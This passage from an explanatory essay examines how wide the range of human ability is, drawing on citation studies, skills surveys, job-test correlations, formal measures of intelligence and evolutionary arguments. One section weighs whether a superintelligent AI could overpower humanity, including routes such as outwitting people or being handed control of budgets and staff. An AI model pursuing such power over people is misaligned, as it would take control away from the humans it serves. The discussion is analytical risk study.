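citations to a paper = Q × p

where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. A scientist's total also depends on the number of papers, N. Measured at the 99th percentile and compared with the median, N is 3.8 times as high, Q is 2.9 times and luck on a single paper is 9.4 times. Luck therefore dominates the fate of any one paper, but over a career of dozens of papers it mostly averages out. Total citations at the 99th percentile are 7.5 times the median, and the top 1% of these physicists receive about 7% of all the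 citations.

Sinatra and colleagues rejected a version of the model in which all scientists had the same Q. They could also estimate Q from a scientist's early papers and predict later citations from it fairly well. Daniel and Todd call Q an "ability factor", which goes further than the evidence. A physicist at a famous laboratory with well-known co-authors and expensive equipment may get more citations per paper throughout a career, and those advantages would show up in the model as a high Q. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research early.

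A test that people take before their careers begin avoids some of these problems. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the maximum score is 42. Daniel and Todd report that each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. Because these percentages compound, ten more points were associated with about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. The competitors were all among the best young mathematicians in their countries, yet those with higher scores still went on to achieve more. But competitors from poorer countries produced less mathematics as adults than competitors from rich countries with the same scores, so part of the difference in output between mathematicians has to do with opportunity.

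The Olympiad score reflects training as well as talent, as does any test at this level. AI Impacts mentions a year of the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, when a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These students had chosen to enter, and most people would have scored zero. AI Impacts uses cases like these to argue that the human range is wide, but adds that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from general ability and how much from learning, separate skills or qualities such as persistence. Two of Shockley's eight factors, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions, depend more on motivation than on intelligence.

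### What people at the lower end can do

Studies of output leave out people who can't do the job at all, but surveys of adult skills include them. For its latest Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 26% of adults were at Level 1 or below in literacy and 25% in numeracy. People at Level 1 in literacy can find a piece of information in a short text or an organised list if it is clearly signposted. Those below Level 1 can at most understand short, simple sentences. People at Level 1 in numeracy can do basic arithmetic with whole numbers or money and read a single figure from a simple table, but they struggle with problems that take several steps, such as working out a proportion. Those below Level 1 can add and subtract small numbers.

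About 18% of adults scored at these low levels in all of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. 12% reached the top two levels in literacy, where people can compare and evaluate long, dense texts, and 14% reached the top two levels in numeracy.

The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey in the United States shows what such levels mean in daily life. About a fifth of adults were at the lowest level, where a typical task was to total two entries on a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence. At the second level, people could find a junction on a street map or work out the difference in price between two theatre tickets. Roughly half of adults were at these two levels. Writing a short letter to explain a mistake on a credit card bill was a third-level task, and explaining in writing how two kinds of employee benefit differed was a fourth-level task. The survey placed people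 at a level if they would probably get about 80% of that level's tasks right, so many of them could sometimes manage a harder one.

Neither survey measured intelligence directly. Some people did badly because they took the test in a language they had learnt late, had left school early or had poor eyesight. An intelligent person who never went to school may be unable to read a bus timetable, but might learn how in a few months of lessons. Lessons help some other people much less. American law bars the armed forces from enlisting anyone below the 10th percentile on their entrance test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 80, although the forces have a strong interest in recruiting anyone they can train.

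For many office tasks, the ratio between the best and the worst adults is meaningless because the worst would produce nothing usable. If a quarter of adults can't reliably work out a proportion, for example, that quarter couldn't do usable work as bookkeepers. The percentages that Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs are small partly because only people who could plausibly do those jobs apply for them.

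### How much ability tests predict

Psychologists use a correlation to measure how well a test predicts performance, with 0 meaning the test is useless and 1 meaning it predicts perfectly. If the correlation is 0.5, people who score one SD higher on the test perform half an SD better at work on average. The square of the correlation, here 0.25, is the share of the variance in performance that can be predicted from the test scores.

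For decades the standard figure for the correlation between general ability tests and job performance was 0.51. The observed correlations are about half as large. Researchers adjust them upward for the same two reasons that Hunter and colleagues adjusted their figures for output. These studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, which lowers the observed correlation. Employers also don't hire people with very low scores, so researchers never see how badly they would have done.

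In 2022 Paul Sackett, who had also co-written the critique of power laws, argued with several colleagues that the second correction had been much too large. Many of the original studies tested people already working in the job, who often hadn't been hired using the test, but researchers had corrected the results as if they had. Without that correction, Sackett and colleagues' estimate for general ability tests fell to 0.31, below their estimate of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions.

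In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that people already in a job are a selected group too. Employers chose them by some method probably related to ability, and some of the weakest have since left or lost their jobs. If so, leaving out the correction makes the estimate too low. Sackett's side answered that the effect is small unless employers selected on the test itself or something very close to it. Better records would settle part of this disagreement, but the old studies seldom say how their workers were hired.

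The first correction, for disagreement between supervisors, matters less. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, defended 0.52 as the best estimate of the correlation between supervisors, while Sackett and colleagues used 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.33 with the first value and 0.31 with the second. The age of the data seems to matter more. In 2024 Sackett and another group of colleagues used only studies from this century and estimated about 0.22.

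Multiplying these correlations by the SD of 48% for complex jobs gives the extra output predicted by a score one SD higher. Someone who scores one SD above the average applicant would produce 0.51 × 48%, or about 24%, more than average on the old estimate, 15% more on the 2022 estimate and 11% more on the 2024 one. (This assumes that tests predict output about as well as they predict supervisors' ratings, which may not be true.) Even 11% would be worthwhile for an employer who hires hundreds of people, but all three figures are far smaller than the gap between the average worker and the best.

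A correlation of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the variance in performance unexplained, but ability may account for more than the other 10%, because a general test can miss abilities that matter in a particular job. Sackman and colleagues gave their programmers a written test of basic programming knowledge. Scores had no detectable relationship with the experienced programmers' performance, but they did correlate with the trainees' class grades. Sackman and colleagues suggested that a general skill matters most at first and that specialised skills replace it as people gain experience. They had only twelve experienced programmers and nine trainees, so they could offer this only as a hypothesis.

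## Intelligence as the capacity to reshape the world

Some AI researchers define intelligence as the capacity to achieve the results one wants, however the brain or machine does it. By this definition, humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees because humans can dam rivers and wipe out smallpox. The definition appeals to people who want to compare animals, humans and machines on one scale. Researchers could also use it to measure how wide the human range is if they had a way to work out a person's score, but so far nobody does.

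### Goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarizes a long list of psychologists' definitions of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a dog, a person or a program.

To get a number out of this, they treat every environment as a kind of game. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then chooses an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for being right. Against fair coins it is best to say "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. An agent's overall score is

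Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

Here π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to pick its next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means adding up, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

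Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. One agent earns a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one. Another earns 0.8 and 1.0. The first agent's weighted total is 0.113 and the second's is 0.101, so the first counts as more intelligent despite doing poorly in the complex environment. In the same way, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a crude program that keeps a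 table of which actions have brought reward, because the crude program learns a little in almost every environment and Deep Blue only plays chess.

That ranking is defensible, but the weights are a problem for anyone interested in human intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less (about twelve typed characters) almost completely determine an agent's score. The differences between Einstein and an ordinary adult presumably show up in environments that take far longer to describe, so the weighting alone would probably put their scores close together. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights.

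Nobody can calculate the score, because that requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The tester would also have to know how the person would do in infinitely many games, but could only try a sample.

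Even under this definition, an agent's score depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If another language swapped the two complexities in the example above, the first agent would score 0.026 and the second 0.126, reversing their order. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that with a suitably contrived language, the agent that Legg and Hutter had regarded as perfect scores close to the minimum, and any program can score close to the maximum.

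Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but didn't know how well they would do in complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human eyes and ears. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky had a different measure, which he called optimization power. *Optimization* (2008), one of his essays on it, starts from a Toyota Corolla. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would give you something that drives, so whoever built it hit a very small target. The measure is the size of the target, expressed in bits:

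optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

If a lock has 1,048,576 settings and only one opens it, a person who opens it has exerted 20 bits of optimisation power, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for one outcome in a million. Someone who gets the second-best of eight outcomes has exerted 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good as the one achieved, and −log₂(2/8) = 2. The measure rises by one bit each time the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved halves.

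Applying this measure to a real person would require knowing that person's complete ranking of outcomes and everything that could have happened. If some outcomes were more likely than others without the person's efforts, it would also require knowing how likely each one was. Yudkowsky wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that exact figures can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

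How wide the human range looks depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that random twitches of the arms and hands would make a drinkable cup of tea once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, and a prize-winning cup once in 2¹⁰¹⁰. Someone who makes ordinary tea then exerts 1,000 bits and a champion 1,010, a difference of 1%. If the baseline is instead what an average adult would do, the ordinary tea-maker's figure drops to about 1 bit and the champion's to around 10. The same two performances look close together against the first baseline and far apart against the second. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that people presume a human level of competence when they judge a solution, so they give no credit for an "obvious" answer that a chimpanzee could never find. He thought this was one reason many people said that AI had made no progress.

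Bits don't measure difficulty very well either. A commenter under the essay compared outputting ten million identical binary digits with outputting ten million that form a nice song when played as a sound file. Only two outputs satisfy the first task, so it takes 9,999,999 bits. Far more satisfy the second, so it takes fewer bits, although it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that a mind that couldn't see the simple rule might well struggle with the first task, and that our sense of what is impressive has to be built from the more basic notion. That seems a fair defence of the measure, but anyone comparing two people probably wants to know which of them did the more impressive thing.

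The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that a village idiot who was told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account would have vastly more optimization power than Einstein. A third imagined a brilliant AI on a disk with no connection to anything it could affect, which would have no optimization power by this measure.

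Yudkowsky's answer was that intelligence is *efficient* optimization across many domains, so one should divide the result by the resources used. Division is a crude correction, since twice the resources seldom give exactly twice the result. It is also unclear what counts as a resource. One reader said that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might be able to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could build no more than a litter for carrying people. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. If language, schooling and published physics all count as resources, Einstein had a great many, and it is hard to say how much of his achievement to credit to his brain.

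### Humans and chimpanzees

The usual argument that small differences in intelligence can have huge effects does not use these calculations. Humans and chimpanzees share a fairly recent ancestor, and their brains have the same main parts, though the human brain is about three times as large. Yet there are eight billion humans, and the survival of the few hundred thousand remaining chimpanzees depends on what humans do with forests. If such a modest change in brains produced such a large change in power, another modest change might do the same, this time to humans' disadvantage.

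The AI researcher François Chollet attacked this way of thinking in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, complaining that believers in such an explosion regard intelligence as a kind of superpower. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would in a sense look like magic to people in 1517.

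His second example points to a problem with the first. People in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, and people 50,000 years ago had roughly the same brains too, though they had stone tools, fire and a total population of a few million at most. Comparing a chimpanzee with a modern human therefore combines the difference in brains with the effects of thousands of generations of discoveries. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) separates these by using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. In these terms, most of the difference between a stone-age camp and a city is due to techne.

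Chollet gave a similar explanation. In a summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that human intelligence is mostly stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and that our environment is now what limits it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich had made the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers also ate nardoo, but didn't know how to remove a substance in it that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills both died. They weren't stupid, but they couldn't work out on their own in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learnt over many generations.

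Henrich also relied on experiments by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and cause and effect, but were far better at learning a solution by watching somebody else. Adult humans would beat chimpanzees at all of these tasks, but the result still suggests that humans learn to copy others early and are unusually good at it.

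Defenders of the original argument reasonably reply that only humans could have accumulated all this. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their baby son. At first she was ahead of the boy at some tasks, but she never learnt to speak, so access to culture can't be the whole explanation.

The two sides fit together if there is a threshold. Suppose that each generation loses some share of what the last one knew and then adds 5% to the rest. If it loses 6%, the stock of knowledge is multiplied by 0.94 × 1.05 = 0.987 and slowly shrinks, until the group has only the few tricks that anyone can reinvent. If it loses only 2%, the stock is multiplied by 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029, and over 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, it grows some 90,000-fold. The figures are made up, but they show how a slight difference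 in how well individuals learn from each other could eventually produce an overwhelming difference between two species.

This also deals with an objection to Chollet that Brendan Dixon raises in Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”*. Dixon broadly shares Chollet's scepticism, but asks where culture came from if people need culture to think. Culture can start from almost nothing, as long as each generation adds slightly more than it loses.

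If the threshold account is right, we can learn little about the human range from the chimpanzee comparison. Two people in the same society inherit the same stock of knowledge, and the more able one does not have 400 generations to compound the advantage. The implications for machines are less clear. An AI that learns from human writing starts with much of our knowledge, so it can't repeat the jump our ancestors made by starting to accumulate knowledge. But it might lose less knowledge and add more per year than we do.

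### Ability and influence among people

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks the ablest people within a society obviously don't have the most influence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he argues that defining intelligence as the ability to reach your goals in many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He attributes power mostly to having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. He guesses that extreme power correlates no better with skill at abstract reasoning than with height, and perhaps worse.

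Swedish records allow a rough check, because for decades the army gave nearly all Swedish men a cognitive test at about 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the results for more than a million men to their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company had scored in about the top 17% on the cognitive test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114 and about level with doctors. He was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and an army psychologist's rating of his character. But one man in six scored at least as high on the cognitive test as the median chief executive, and hardly any of them run a large company.

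In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the cognitive test scores and pay of 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose steeply with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The sociologists suggest that family background and early advantages that build on themselves matter more at the top.

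It is not very surprising that the highest earners average only about one SD above the mean in ability. Suppose earnings, suitably rescaled, follow a normal curve and have a correlation of 0.4 with ability. The top 1% are on average 2.67 SDs above the mean in earnings, so their expected ability is 0.4 × 2.67, or about 1.1, SDs above the mean. Any imperfect correlation would put top earners closer to the mean in ability than in earnings, even if nothing held back the cleverest people. The levelling-off of ability among the highest earners would need a further explanation, but it may not be general. *Steeper at the Top* (Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, 2024) examined similar army tests in Norway and Finland and found that scores kept rising with earnings. Researchers therefore disagree about the plateau, but they agree that ability and pay are only loosely related.

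Chollet had argued for a plateau in achievement too. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he wrote that there is no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. He noted that Richard Feynman reported a score of 126 and James Watson 124, while few of the roughly 50,000 people alive with an IQ of 170 or more will do anything a tenth as important as Watson did.

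This doesn't account for how rare such people are. At one person in 650,000, there are about 12,000 of them worldwide. (Chollet's estimate of 50,000 fits an SD of 16, which some older tests used, instead of 15.) About 650 million people are between 120 and 135, more than 50,000 times as many. Even if somebody above 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make about fifty times as many. We would therefore expect to find a couple of famous scientists with scores in the 120s whether or not the benefits of intelligence level off, and a single test is imprecise anyway. The Mathematical Olympiad contestants provide better evidence because their results compare rates of achievement. Their later achievements kept rising with their scores, which counts against a plateau, at least in mathematics.

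### When one person disappears

Sudden deaths of leaders come closer than correlations to an experiment on how much one person changes, since correlations can't rule out that someone else would have done the same in that position. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, at times unrelated to the state of the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest under autocrats and hard to detect where parliaments and courts limited what a leader could do.

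"Better" here only means that growth was higher, and Jones and Olken did not measure the leaders' intelligence. Their study does show how much the office matters. The same person would apparently change a country a good deal as a dictator and much less as a prime minister.

In science, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues have used deaths in the same way. *Superstar Extinction* (2010) follows the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) looks at whole fields after 452 such deaths. Former collaborators published much less in the dead scientist's field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more there, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant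 to challenge a leading figure. So a star influences a field partly by making discoveries and partly by keeping other people's ideas out, and only the discoveries look much like intelligence.

Older evidence suggests that many discoveries would have been made without their discoverers. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such "multiples" with Elinor Barber and found that 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

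Individual scientists could still matter even if many discoveries are made more than once. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each pick an apple at random from a tree with a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples are picked by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four. Doubles are three times as common as triples, and triples four times as common as quadruples, roughly as in Merton's list. But nobody picks the other 368 apples. So even when multiples are common, more than a third of the available discoveries may have to wait, and a list of multiples can't show how many did.

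Merton thought genius was real despite multiples. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 of them, and that some thirty other scientists, several of them famous, had together made the discoveries Kelvin made alone. On this view, a great scientist contributes as much as a couple of dozen good ones, mainly by making discoveries sooner. That is a large effect for one person, although thirty good physicists could take Kelvin's place.

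### Whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage

Katja Grace drew on many of these themes in a list of objections to the usual case for extinction risk from AI. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply to her, reduces that case to three claims: superhuman AI will have goals, the goals will be bad, and the AI will be superior enough to overpower humanity. Only the third depends on how much power intelligence brings.

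Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from intelligence, but mostly other people's. An AI could therefore surpass any individual human without surpassing what humans can do together, which Grace thinks is the comparison that matters. She adds that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and that an AI may have little of any of them. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring power, since elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

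The elephant comparison is weak evidence if accumulation has a threshold, because neither species has crossed it. The other comparisons are stronger, but they cover only a narrow range of intelligence. Height matters in basketball, but it predicts little about which professional players earn the most, because nearly all of them are already very tall. Similarly, executives and physicists can all speak, read and plan, and their remaining differences may be small compared with the difference between them and an agent outside the human range.

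Shared institutions probably weaken the link between ability and power further. A chief executive of middling ability can hire physicists who are cleverer, and contracts and property law let the executive keep most of what their work earns. The physicists don't take over the company, partly because the police would stop them and partly because most of them prefer doing research. A low correlation between ability and power inside such a system shows that the rules work on humans, who are roughly equal in strength and need the same society to survive, whereas chimpanzees never had rules that bound humans.

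Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages can also bring large returns, so diminishing returns to computing need not keep AI weak. The simplest case is chess, where a modest edge on each move adds up to a near-certain win over a whole game. Much of life may not work this way. A company that makes slightly better decisions than its rivals usually gains only a slightly larger market share, which it can still lose through bad luck.

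A commenter under Patel's essay objected that groups with greater "collective intelligence" generally do prevail over other groups, even if their cleverest members don't lead them. The commenter added that an AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which hardly any human does. Patel would accept part of this. He cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income but strongly related to a nation's success. National test scores partly reflect schooling and health, so some of this relationship must come from wealth raising scores. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, which seems more plausible than a lone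 AI outthinking everyone.

Another dispute is whether the case for extinction risk uses one notion of intelligence throughout. The case combines the claim that AI will become superintelligent with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. According to Häggström (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the first claim is about general intelligence and the second about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goals one has. Defining intelligence by its effect on the world avoids the problem, because both claims are then about instrumental intelligence. Yudkowsky took this approach in *Optimization* when he wrote that an AI that destroys humanity has still done so, whether or not anyone agrees to call it intelligent.

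That move makes position and resources relevant again. An AI could get them by outwitting people, a possibility that Grace doubts and the chimpanzee comparison illustrates. It could also get them the way a chief executive does, because owners find it profitable to put it in charge of budgets and staff. It wouldn't need to be cleverer than everyone it directs to get them this way.

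## Why people with similar brains differ so much

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that only "engine tweaks" separate Einstein from the village idiot. If the argument holds, developers who can build a machine as capable as the weakest adult should need little more effort to match the most capable. The biology is fairly sound, but the inference from it to engineering is much weaker.

### From one design to a narrow range

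The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides explain in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that a complex organ depends on many genes working together. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so children reliably get a working set only if almost everyone carries it.

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, so the genes would help almost nobody and natural selection couldn't spread them as a set. Complex machinery has to evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, then gene B spreads because it improves on A and most people now have A. By the time the machinery has dozens of parts, nearly everyone has all of them.

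Human stomachs vary in size and shape but share the same basic design, and Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of minds. We may all have the same machinery for aggression, for example, while some people inherit a tendency to anger more easily. Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection can preserve several variants of a trait when rare ones have an advantage, as when predators look for the most common colour of prey and overlook the others. A species can also have two designs, such as male and female, if a simple genetic switch determines which one develops.

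Yudkowsky concludes from this that Einstein can't have had a mental organ that other people lack. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common variants that happened to work well together, like a bird with slightly smoother feathers on the same wings as every other bird. The argument for a narrow range also relies on the premise that getting from one minor version of a design to another takes little engineering work.

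A commenter under the essay pointed out that gene B can spread even if only 20% of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm without it. B's advantage is then a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A, which may be enough for B to spread. So complex adaptations needn't be quite as universal as Yudkowsky says, but this is far from showing that geniuses have extra machinery.

The main problem is the premise about engineering. Tooby and Cosmides themselves remark that changing almost any one part of a car engine enough will stop it. A stalled engine has the same design as a running one, but a mechanic who doesn't know where the fault is may need days to fix it.

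### Broken parts

AI Impacts gives a similar reply based on mutational load, the slightly harmful genetic variants that each person carries. New mutations add to this load in every generation, and selection reduces it because people with more of these variants have slightly fewer surviving children.

Suppose each person is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and selection removes 1% of the stock per generation. The stock stops growing when losses equal gains. If N is the number of harmful mutations an average person carries,

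0.01 × N = 1, so N = 100

If the mutations are independent, the standard deviation of the number per person is about √100, or 10. Roughly one person in six then carries 110 or more, and one in six carries 90 or fewer. If each mutation reduces a person's output on some task by 1%, someone with 90 produces 1.2 times as much as someone with 110. If each reduces it by 5%, the ratio is 2.8. The numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to improve a brain with no harmful mutations.

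*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a hundred identical machines. If you break one random part in each, some will stop, some will slow down, some will fail occasionally, and some will work as before.

The post adds that much of the apparent difference in ability comes from practice. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so he should be compared with people who have practised as much. That seems right for chess. The post also claims that people hardly differ in how well they learn, mostly because we all read and listen at similar speeds, but two people can read a proof at the same speed even if only one of them understands it.

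Mutational load undermines the arguments of both those who infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly and those who infer from the wide differences between people that it will cross slowly. An observation supports a theory only if it would be less likely were the theory false. Suppose someone gives even odds on whether a human-level mind is easy or hard to improve, and thinks there is a 90% chance of seeing wide differences between people in either case. Seeing them leaves the odds even. The similarity of human brains doesn't change the odds either, because sexual reproduction would produce it whether improvement was easy or hard.

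Repairing a fault can also be much easier than designing something new, but mainly when the fault can be found by comparison with intact copies. Geneticists can compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people, but a company whose AI performs like a weak human has no fault-free version of the same AI to compare it with.

### Alexander's explanations

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander asks why computers took decades to get from mediocre to outstanding human performance at games such as chess, if human brains are so alike. He first considers mutational load. It explains why people differ, but he can't see why those differences should be large compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person. His objection is fair, but AI Impacts had used mutational load to discourage inferences and hadn't claimed that it determines the size of the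 range.

Alexander then suggests that people do tasks like chess on hardware built for something else. The brain does complicated calculations every time we catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one inside the game, and it does only a couple of operations per second. If people play chess in this roundabout way, the worst players may be close to the worst possible, and a small difference in how well people can use the underlying hardware could make a huge difference to their results, which would also explain calculating prodigies.

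Driving bothered Alexander because it didn't seem to fit this explanation. It uses abilities we did evolve, such as recognising objects and moving around them, yet the human range seemed wide there too, since his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. Driving isn't a clean test, because bad drivers are often drunk, tired or impatient, and their eyesight and coordination may be as good as anyone's.

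Alexander also drew another possible explanation from driving. Self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. Machines may be far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that falls among human scores, and may not spend years at a human level of anything. Alexander thought this was no doubt true, but was surprised that the average landed within the human range so often.

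One commenter gave a good partial explanation, which is that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance. Nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets or in political glad-handing. If so, the famous examples overstate how often machines stay near the human level. This explains which tasks we choose to watch, but not why machines then take decades to cross the human range on them.

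Alexander's last candidate explanation is that humans are far more intelligent than every other animal. A person could have many small defects and fall a long way short of Einstein, yet still be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. He thought this explained all the data very well, and his only objection was a feeling that it couldn't possibly be true. To make the idea less shocking, he compared brains with whales' bodies. Small land animals evolved into whales fairly quickly once there was a way of life in which enormous size was useful, and two kinds of blue whale now differ in size by more than an entire elephant.

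He also looked for a real measure to replace his invented scores. The encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). So the quotient doesn't show which drawing is right unless there is a reason to prefer one kind of scale.

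### What brain size explains

People's brains vary considerably in size. In scans from a large British health study, average brain volume was 1,168 cm³, with an SD of 111 cm³, or 9.5% (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*). Some of this variation is a difference between the sexes. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* gives averages of 1,187 cm³ for men and 1,073 cm³ for women in the same health study, with an SD of about 8% within each sex.

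An answer under Ben Pace's *Why so much variance in human intelligence?* (2019) uses this spread to measure how far other species are from humans. If one SD is 10%, each SD multiplies brain size by 1.1. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and 1.1¹² is about 3.1, so the two species are around 12 SDs apart. Humans have over a thousand times as many neurons as mice, which puts those two species 74 SDs apart. Most people fall within two SDs of the average, so on this measure they are much closer to each other than to either animal.

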